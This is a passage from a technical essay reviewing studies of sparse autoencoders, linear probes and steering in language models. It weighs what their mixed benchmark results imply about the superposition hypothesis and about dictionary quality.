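- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case no small set of latents would capture it. A linear probe could still succeed by mixing a great many of them.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
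- The latents may represent accidental differences between the datasets just as cleanly as they represent harm, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the latter.

They guess that several of these explanations are true at once. The explanation that harmful intent is too complicated for a few latents is the task-mismatch account. Distorted or missing concepts could come from poor training, the wrong objective or features that aren't single directions. The last explanation fits none of the five accounts well, because it concerns how the probe selects latents and could apply even to a perfect dictionary. None of the four explanations requires superposition to be false.

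SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed differences of this sort before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the correction.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A result on one task could reflect a bad choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different public collection of SAEs. To build an SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between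 the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

With this many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. To guard against this, the researchers used a method they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the best of the five standard methods on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The difference between the two test scores is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. It can be negative, because the method that does best on validation data may do worse on test data.

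With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. That was no great surprise, since SAEs lose some information and a large dataset leaves little need for their help. The team therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set, down to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
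- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on shifted data, such as prompts translated into another language.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. (With flipped labels or shifted data, validation scores are a poor guide to test scores, so there the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it isn't active on the French phrase at all. These scores are consistent with two explanations. The network may have a feature for the English phrase alone, which the SAE found. Or it may have one feature for living rooms in any language, which the SAE split up, much as absorption takes *short* away from the "begins with S" latent.

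Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in score on shifted data. They had a language model rank the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then kept only the best. On two of the three tasks they tried, this raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were far smaller than the original drop, so the relevant latents themselves were failing to generalise.

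#### How a stronger rival removed the gains

Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

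The Anthropic comparison had given the rival the same treatment, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations. But the residual stream has no privileged coordinates, so the maximum of one coordinate means little. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better rival that learns two directions, $q$ to decide which tokens matter and $v$ to read off the property. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its score for a prompt is

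$$\sum_t a_t \,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}.$$

When this rival was included and each side used validation data to choose between the last token and the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The dictionaries were the same throughout. The win counts are also small. The paper reports using 60 datasets for this experiment, but the three percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, and no other total up to 60 fits.

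Kantamneni and Engels describe the same experience more generally in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results for SAEs would disappear once they put real effort into the baseline.

A partial exception came from a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar and often disagreed with the labels. A panel of three language models also disagreed with the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On these mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the panel more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did, presumably because the SAE was trained without them. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The logistic regression could also point researchers to mislabelled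 sentences.

#### Did better SAEs make better probes?

According to the optimizer account, SAEs do badly because training stops short of the best dictionary. If so, SAEs that do better on their own objective should also make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that newer designs had clearly improved at reconstruction for a given sparsity, so better reconstruction had mostly failed to improve probing.

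Dictionary size also mattered little, even though it ranged from 16,000 to about a million latents. That makes it less likely that the relevant features were missing just because the dictionary was too small. Allowing more latents to be active at once did help.

These results count only modestly against the optimizer account, because none of the designs may have come close to the best possible dictionary. The objective account fits the results better, because getting closer to the wrong target brings no benefit. The task-mismatch account also fits them better. Better reconstruction doesn't obviously fix whatever caused the earlier failures, so the failures of newer designs add little to the case against superposition.

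### Steering, and how to choose a latent

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents. A language model writes each description from text on which the latent is active. A second language model then wrote examples of text with each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The SAE got no training examples and instead used the latent that the description came from.

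To steer with a latent, the researchers added a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while the model responded to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave the response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, gives examples of how the scale works. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives an overall score of $3/(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) = 1.5$. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing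 Beijing. That response scored 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

The table shows some of the average scores that Wu and colleagues obtained.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
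| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means, one of the simplest supervised methods, beat the SAE at both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

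The two SAE rows come from the same dictionaries. For the second row, Wu and colleagues ignored the automatic descriptions of the latents and picked whichever latent best separated the labelled training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and closed nine tenths of the gap to the best method. Most of the SAE's deficit in detection therefore came from the descriptions, which often did not match what the latents detect. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions.

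A method that used only the text's word counts, and none of the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the same task. A high detection score on AxBench is therefore weak evidence about how a network represents concepts, whether it is the linear probe's 0.940 or the SAE's 0.917.

The methods rank differently on steering than on detection, which a single ranking of SAEs against simple methods would hide. The linear probe was among the best at detection but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing latents with labels helped a lot with detection but didn't help with steering at all. So a direction that is good for detecting a property in the activations can be a poor one for changing what the model does.

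#### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the descriptions with labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored every pair of latent and tag by how well the predictions matched the users' tags. They then dropped rare tags and latents that scored low on an existing measure of steering ability, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

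On several of the 11 forums, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged about 0.6 on the 9B model and the SAE averaged between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting remained better. The gain also appeared in a layer that the researchers had held back when tuning their method.

They give evidence that both the choice of latents and the new labels mattered. When they tested randomly chosen latents with the original Neuronpedia descriptions, they got roughly the poor scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Their selected latents still steered better than random ones when given the original descriptions. Measuring steering ability beforehand helped only a little, because a latent that was active on posts about a topic would usually make the model write about that topic when turned up. For these latents at least, StefanHex's worry that an SAE may describe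 the dataset and not the model looks less serious.

The comparison favors SAEs more than AxBench did. AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the dictionary captured well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The LoRA score was taken from AxBench, so it might also have been higher if they had rerun LoRA on the new concepts. They also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with the SAEs available for it, but could not steer that model well.

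Other differences between the studies probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen used sparser SAEs in their main experiments, but found that denser ones did about as well. They also present tuning the steering strength separately for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also tuned it separately for each concept, though on 5 instructions rather than Jørgensen and Hansen's 15.

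Together, the two studies show that an SAE's score can change a great deal while its dictionary stays the same. The clearest example is the jump in detection within AxBench, where only the choice of latent differed. So a benchmark score also depends on whether someone picks the right latent for the task. An SAE could contain a latent that perfectly matches a concept and still fail because that latent's published description is wrong. AxBench's low SAE scores are therefore weaker evidence against the dictionaries than they first appeared, and even weaker evidence against superposition.

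The reply doesn't do much to support superposition either, since a network without superposition also has directions that affect its output. Fifty good latents per forum, out of a dictionary of 131,000, are also weak evidence about the rest. Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for ways to identify the good ones in advance, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

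### What the laboratories concluded

The DeepMind team decided to put less effort into improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result had changed their minds very much, since nobody knew yet which tasks suit SAEs. They worried about how few successes there were, because if SAEs were a large step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They cited Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench and a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and speculated that the field had invested too heavily in SAEs. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model.

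The team's own study, AxBench and most of the work by Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs or fine-tuned versions of them. The failures are therefore far from independent evidence about superposition, though this hardly matters for deciding whether to keep working on such SAEs.

Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs clearly fall far short of capturing a canonical set of "true concepts" inside a model, and they were unsure whether any such set exists. If it doesn't, one version of the no-surplus account is right. But they didn't show that it doesn't exist, and one possible explanation they gave for the probing result is that the model has true concepts and the SAE learned them badly.

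In December 2025, the DeepMind team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and believed this approach had already proved more promising.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had helped to make SAEs popular, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate model misbehavior and the concern that models increasingly reason without writing down their steps, so their output reveals less.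 These reasons would apply equally whether or not networks use superposition. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. This is closer to a scientific result, but superposition would itself make such an account difficult, so the difficulty hardly counts against the hypothesis.

Nor did Anthropic give up SAEs. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and introduced a new variety.

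A laboratory's investment in SAEs succeeds only if every step from superposition to a useful result holds and SAEs outperform simpler methods. Research managers who were 95% sure of superposition could still reasonably stop the work if they thought the remaining steps had a one in ten chance of holding, or if a linear probe already performed the task well enough. We therefore can't infer from either laboratory's change of priorities how probable it considers superposition to be.

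In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition was not what made neurons polysemantic in the early networks that convinced much of the field, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata based this view on direct study of neurons and circuits, not on how SAEs score on practical tasks.

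## Whether a perfect dictionary would have passed those tests

The practical tests count against SAE dictionaries only if a better dictionary would have scored better. In 2025, two readers of those studies doubted that it would. Demian Till, commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, imagined an ideal SAE that finds every feature a model represents at a layer, gets each latent's direction exactly right and has no reconstruction error. Till thought researchers with such SAEs could basically work out how the model operates, but that an ideal SAE might still do worse than ordinary probes on the 113 tasks. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a similar objection to the DeepMind study. Marks wrote that even if SAEs split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalise much better than linear ones.

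A perfect dictionary might have failed those tests because a concept may combine too many features for a sparse probe to use. This was the first explanation the DeepMind team gave for its own result. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a possible example from physics. A linear probe on all 256 dimensions of the model's representation predicts the error in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passes the validation tests for that quantity. Many properties of an event could affect the error, so there may be no single feature for it.

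The model may also have no direction for the concept at the layer under test. Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for every task, the one where the standard methods did best on average. If a concept has its own direction only at some other layer, a linear probe can still do fairly well by adding up many weakly related features, which a sparse probe can't do. Till suggested letting each method choose among several layers. One reply was that this was a fair point but would probably make little difference. Some concepts may not be represented linearly at any layer. Till doubted, for example, that Gemma 2 9B has a direction for whether the second half of a prompt follows from the first, unless the prompt asks about it.

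Or the model's category may differ from the one used to label the data. A commenter on the DeepMind study imagined a model with a feature for "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A perfect SAE would find schmarmful intent and lose points on the benchmark because of the difference.

### Rewriting a linear probe as a probe on latents

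These arguments assume that there is only one perfect dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves this under three strong conditions: every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ entries, different sparse sums stay distinguishable, and every combination of $K$ entries occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of this kind is both as small and as sparse, and any smaller one needs at least $2K$ active entries on some input. The absorption example violates the third condition, because "is the word *short*" never occurs without "begins with S". The theorem also doesn't show that real models have such a dictionary.

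If one exists, and an SAE has found it, then $h = Dz$ exactly (leaving out the constant offset). A linear probe scores an activation by its product with a weight vector $w$, so

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot (Dz) = (D^\top w) \cdot z.$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the latents, with weights $D^\top w$. It gives the same score as the original probe on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A researcher with a perfect dictionary could therefore train a linear probe on the activations, convert its weights, and get the same performance. A probe on the perfect dictionary's latents can do worse only if it is restricted to some of them or is fitted badly.

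The limit on latents can greatly lower a probe's score. Suppose the target is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance, whose directions are perpendicular to each other and to every other feature's. A linear probe that adds up the 100 directions recovers the target exactly. Each feature accounts for 1% of the variance, so even with a perfect dictionary, the best probe on 16 latents has an $R^2$ of 0.16. A probe on 128 latents could use all 100 and reach 1.

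We can translate this into the AUROC scores that the studies report. If the task is to say whether the sum is above its median, and the sums are roughly normally distributed, a probe whose score has correlation $r$ with the target has

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{\sqrt2}.$$

With 16 latents, $r = \sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$ and the AUROC is 0.68, compared with 1 for the linear probe. Under the same assumptions, the latent for schmarmful intent has an AUROC of 0.987. It would misorder about one pair in 80, whereas DeepMind's linear probe misordered about one in 1,000. So we should expect a small gap if the model's category differs slightly from the benchmark's.

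This doesn't explain the DeepMind result, because there about 20 latents were enough to fit the familiar data, and the sparse probes did poorly on unfamiliar prompts. But the identity suggests how a perfect dictionary could produce the same pattern. The converted probe gives latent $i$ the weight $d_i \cdot w$, the overlap between that latent's direction and the probe. If related features have similar directions, a linear probe trained on prompts about weapons and drugs will also give some weight to a feature for fraud. A sparse probe limited to 20 latents chosen using the same prompts gives fraud no weight. Nobody has shown that this happened in the DeepMind study, but the possibility is a reason to doubt the prediction that sparse probes would generalise better.

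A low sparse-probe score can also come from a bad dictionary that reconstructs perfectly. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder. Rotating its latents changes neither the reconstruction nor what a probe on all the latents can compute, but a probe on only a few may do worse. If two independent features have equal variance, a 45-degree rotation lowers the best single latent's $R^2$ for either feature from 1 to 1/2. So we can't tell from the sparse-probe score alone whether the concept is spread over many true features or the SAE has learned the wrong axes.

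### Loss in the reconstruction

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs lose at detection for a different reason: a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the activation, which leaves less to predict a concept from. This is true of real SAEs but not of a perfect one. Less information also doesn't always make a linear probe worse, because the encoder's ReLU can make the remaining information easier to read, as it does in the one-dimensional code.

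More generally, an overcomplete dictionary allows more linear probes than the activation does. The converted weights $D^\top w$ have only as many degrees of freedom as the layer has dimensions, while a probe on the latents can weight each latent separately. If a concept is a single feature in superposition, a perfect dictionary should match the linear probe with one latent and may beat it. The perfect-dictionary argument is therefore a better excuse for SAEs' poor performance on complicated concepts than on simple ones.

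A limit on the number of latents cannot explain losses on the reconstruction itself, because Smith and colleagues set no limit there. A perfect dictionary would have lost nothing on that test, whatever the concept and however the model represented it. The drop they measured on unfamiliar prompts therefore reflects a defect in the dictionary, and it is better evidence of the dictionary's quality than the sparse-probe scores are.

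Researchers already knew that those SAEs reconstructed imperfectly, but not that the missing part mattered for this task. The reconstruction error couldn't have shown them this because, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, squared error doesn't directly measure whether a target remains predictable. If a probe relies on a direction with 0.5% of the variance in $h$, an SAE could explain 99% of the variance and omit that direction entirely.

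### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

Marks was replying to Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 datasets. Nanda had written that the early hopes for SAEs were that they would find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. Nanda wrote that the DeepMind study had tested the last two. Marks thought it had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That claim about classifiers could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly.

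Marks accepted some evidence against SAEs in particular, such as poor reconstruction and latents that aren't crisp. But Marks thought that when a method that needs no understanding of the model beats an SAE, the main lesson is that the task didn't call for interpretability. On this view, a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't an interpretability method. The DeepMind team partly agreed, writing that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

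People want to detect harmful intent, and Nanda first replied that he would have been happy with an SAE that came close to the linear probe. But a large gap between the two suggested that the SAE had missed the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

If harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, a large gap is likely even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that harmful intent is spread over many features. A sound dictionary might then produce a large gap with probability 0.9 if it is spread out and 0.1 if it isn't, or 0.5 overall. For a flawed dictionary, the figures might be 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.8 overall. The gap would then favour a flawed dictionary by only 8 to 5, which is weak evidence. The loss on the reconstruction is much stronger evidence of a flawed dictionary, because a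 sound one should show almost no loss there whether or not harmful intent is spread out.

In his second reply, Nanda repeated the DeepMind team's worry that there were few successes, and added that those few seemed contrived or limited to discovery.

This is a strong argument about SAEs but a much weaker one about superposition. Suppose the probability of seeing so few successes is 0.2 if SAEs are a major advance and 0.8 if they aren't. Suppose also that, before this evidence, SAEs had a 30% chance of being a major advance if superposition holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the odds on superposition start at 4:1, seeing so few successes lowers the probability that SAEs are a major advance from 26% to 8%, but it lowers the odds on superposition only to about 3.4:1.

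### What the success of linear probes implies

The linear probes' strong performance might seem to count against superposition. If each concept people care about can be read off with a single direction, perhaps the network does not need to represent its features in overlapping directions.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims that researchers often confuse. A concept is linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of directions and one of them belongs to the concept. It is linearly accessible if a linear map can recover its value from the activation. Under superposition, a concept can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. They estimate that with a million features and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features and a linear one needs about 20,000, ignoring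 constant factors. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one.

Linear probes could still work in such a model. The larger figure is for recovering every feature from every allowed combination, including the worst ones. A benchmark task is much easier, because it tests for one concept and averages the results over the inputs in its dataset.

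A rough calculation shows how much easier. Let the concept contribute 1 to the probe's score when it is present, and let $k$ other features of equal strength be active, with random directions in $m$ dimensions. Each overlaps with the concept's direction by about $1/\sqrt m$, with random sign, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. An AUROC of 0.999 requires the signal to be about 4.4 times that standard deviation, so $k$ can be at most about $m/19$. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe could reach DeepMind's score with about 210 other features active on each input. This result is the same whether the network has ten thousand features in total or ten million.

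AUROC is also a lenient measure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The one-dimensional code limits any linear readout to an $R^2$ of 1/2, but $h$ is still usually higher when the first feature is present than when it is absent. At $p = 0.05$ its AUROC is $1 - p/2 + p^2/2$, or 0.976, and it rises towards 1 as the features become rarer. A linear classifier can get a high AUROC even on a feature that shares its only dimension with another.

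A successful probe shows that a plane separates most inputs with the concept from most inputs without it. This limits how strongly nonlinear the code for the concept can be on the inputs tested. The limit is more informative when the probe also works on new kinds of input, as DeepMind's did, because linear probes on artificial data can fail when features occur in new combinations. But the probe could be detecting a single feature or a mixture of hundreds, since by the identity above every linear probe is a weighted sum of features.

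The success of probes is also weak evidence about the features nobody probed. Researchers can probe only for properties they have labels for, and these tend to be common or important. According to the superposition hypothesis, rare features are the most likely to share dimensions. Probes are therefore about as likely to succeed on familiar concepts with superposition as without it, so their success should barely change the odds that the hypothesis is true.

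### Fairer tasks

In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that interpretability is unlikely to beat standard machine learning at anything people can easily observe and label. Building an accurate classifier from good labels is a central example. Interpretability has a better chance when researchers can't get the right data.

One such task is to remove a known confound without labels that separate it from the target. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female, so the classifier mostly learned gender. In their method, SHIFT, a person reads descriptions of the SAE latents that influence the classifier and switches off those irrelevant to profession. Shi and colleagues report accuracy on balanced test data for the group on which the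 classifier does worst. In the small model Pythia-70M, it rose from 24.4% to 76.0% after the person switched off 55 of 67 latents, while switching off the same number at random had no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, SHIFT raised it from 18.2% to 50.0%. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 92.9%, close to the 93.1% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

The perfect-dictionary argument is weaker here, because a person has to find gender among the latents and remove it without damaging the information about profession. Even this test may be too easy, though. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. SHIFT might just be an elaborate way of deleting words, and Marks will keep worrying about this until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion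 fails.

SAEs have their best record in discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that in the best-known failures, the researcher named the concept in advance, while in the successes the SAE supplied it. In one success, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of news headlines and picked out latents that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline. A language model then turned these latents into hypotheses in plain words. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those from topic models or from simply prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. A linear probe can't discover concepts this way, because training one requires labels for a concept someone has already thought of.

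Discovery is a fairer test of SAEs as tools, but a less demanding test of the dictionary. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and ignore the latent. Success at discovery is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the model's features.

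Predicting the model's own behaviour would be a more demanding test. The commenter who invented schmarmful intent proposed using a model's activations partway through a prompt to predict whether it will refuse the request. The labels would then come from the model, so a difference between its categories and ours could no longer explain a failure. If refusal depends on a few features, a sparse probe on a good dictionary should match a linear probe and might generalise better. If it depends on hundreds, the limit on latents would still reduce the sparse probe's accuracy, so researchers should also report results for a probe on the full reconstruction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests related tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

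Fairer tasks don't always give better measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. The automated test of removing spurious correlations did so badly that the paper recommends against using it. The most reliable metric was a version of $k$-sparse probing, the kind of test that Marks and Till objected to, although even this was poor at separating variants of the same SAE design. This result is compatible with their objection, because sparse probing can help to rank dictionaries against each other even if the best possible dictionary would lose to a linear probe.

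## Experiments on artificial data with known features

To compare an SAE's dictionary with the true features, researchers have to build the activations themselves. They pick more feature directions than dimensions. For each input, they randomly choose a few directions to be active and add them up. Then they train an SAE on the sums and compare its dictionary with the original directions.

With artificial data, the first two links in the chain from superposition to a good benchmark score hold by construction, and the last doesn't apply if researchers compare directions instead of task scores. A failure must then come from the objective, the training, the encoder or the data. If too many features are active at once in too few dimensions, the activations may not determine the features' strengths, in which case no tool could recover them.

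SAEs became popular partly because they passed an early version of this test in Conjecture's experiments. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al.) points out that such tests typically used only about two latents per dimension, whereas SAEs trained on real models often use 32 or more.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and made about 20 of them active on each input. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few, from progressively longer stretches of the list, and from the whole dictionary.

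When all features were equally common, the last three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent close to the true direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

An explained variance of 67% sounds respectable, but here it means very little. Take 3,200 completely random directions and, for each activation, pick the 20 that overlap with it most. In 100 dimensions, a random direction's overlap with an activation has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 20 largest overlaps out of 3,200 average about 0.28. If we add up the 20 directions with equal weights, they contribute $20 \times 0.28 = 5.6$ along the activation and about $\sqrt{20\,(1-0.28^2)} \approx 4.3$ at right angles to it. After rescaling, the sum explains

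$$\frac{5.6^2}{5.6^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 0.63$$

of the variance. So the three failing SAEs reconstructed the data only slightly better than a dictionary that had learned nothing.

The true dictionary wouldn't do much better with such a simple encoder. The active features interfere with each other, and any of the 3,180 absent features could have a high reading by chance. By a rough estimate, two thirds of the 20 highest readings belong to absent features, and the true dictionary explains a little over 70% of the variance. The activations were so crowded that training rewarded finding the right directions only slightly. But TopK did find them, so the data alone can't explain why the other three didn't. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit on every input makes training less likely to settle on another solution.

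In a second version of the data, the features had very different frequencies, as they seem to in practice. The rarest appeared about 3 times in a million inputs and the most common about 6 times in a hundred. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were exactly the most common ones, they account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences. On the same assumption, the 7 to 9% that the other SAEs recovered account for 50 to 59%. The 57% of features that TopK missed contribute only 1 or 2% of the variance, so learning them would do little to reduce the reconstruction error that an SAE is trained to minimize. This makes it harder to use SAEs to find rare but dangerous concepts in a language model.

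### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the dictionary from the encoder by pairing each dictionary with a second way of reading off the coefficients. FISTA is an algorithm that works on one activation at a time and looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The iterative algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero. At each step it adjusts all of them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them towards zero. A coefficient can become nonzero early and return to zero later, once others account for the activation better. An SAE's encoder computes its coefficients in a single pass, so it can't revise them this way.

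The artificial data had between 50 and 10,000 features, with about 10 active at a time. The test data contained new combinations of features. When the first feature was active in training, the other active features came from one half of the list, and in the test they came from the other half. The main measure was the average correlation between recovered and true feature strengths, after matching latents to features.

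With the true dictionary, FISTA reached a correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones, at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, the correlation was usually between 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA made little difference. Tuning $\lambda$ raised the correlation somewhat, for instance from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features, but most of the gap remained. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the dictionary's directions are wrong.

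TopK was again the exception, at least on small problems. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but with 5,000 features, almost all the latents it activated were the wrong ones.

I would not put much weight on the largest problems, though, for any method.

With 5,000 training activations and 10 active features in each, each of the 10,000 features appears only about five times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose experiments are discussed below, trained on 200 million activations. The ReLU and JumpReLU results also need care, because these SAEs were trained with a sparsity penalty a thousand times smaller than the one in FISTA, so they were hardly sparse. On the problem with 100 features, they activated about 90% of their latents on each input, when only 10 features were active.

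More data did not fix the SAEs' poor performance on that problem. Most stayed at correlations of about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 activations. A classical dictionary-learning method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary reached 0.98 with only 1,000. It minimises nearly the same quantity as the original SAE, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. An objective of this kind can therefore have a good solution close to the true dictionary. This supports the optimizer account, although the difference in penalties makes the comparison imperfect. The classical method also learned much faster when it started from TopK's dictionary, needing about 5 rounds of updates instead of about 50 to reach a correlation of 0.94.

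Barez and colleagues write that solving for each activation separately does not scale to modern language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues nevertheless ran this classical method on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. Probes on its coefficients averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for linear probes on the activations. If the optimizer account is right, a better way of learning the dictionary should help. Here it did, but accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with the TopK SAE.

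#### Linear probes on the same data

Linear probes recovered the features less accurately as superposition grew. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between the probes' outputs and the true feature strengths was below 0.1. Some decline is unavoidable, because when $d$ independent features share $m$ dimensions, the best linear readouts have an average $R^2$ of at most $m/d$. For the two features in one dimension, this limit is one half.

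But for the one feature that the task tested, the probe's AUROC on new combinations stayed at about 0.93, which is another example of how lenient one-concept benchmarks are.

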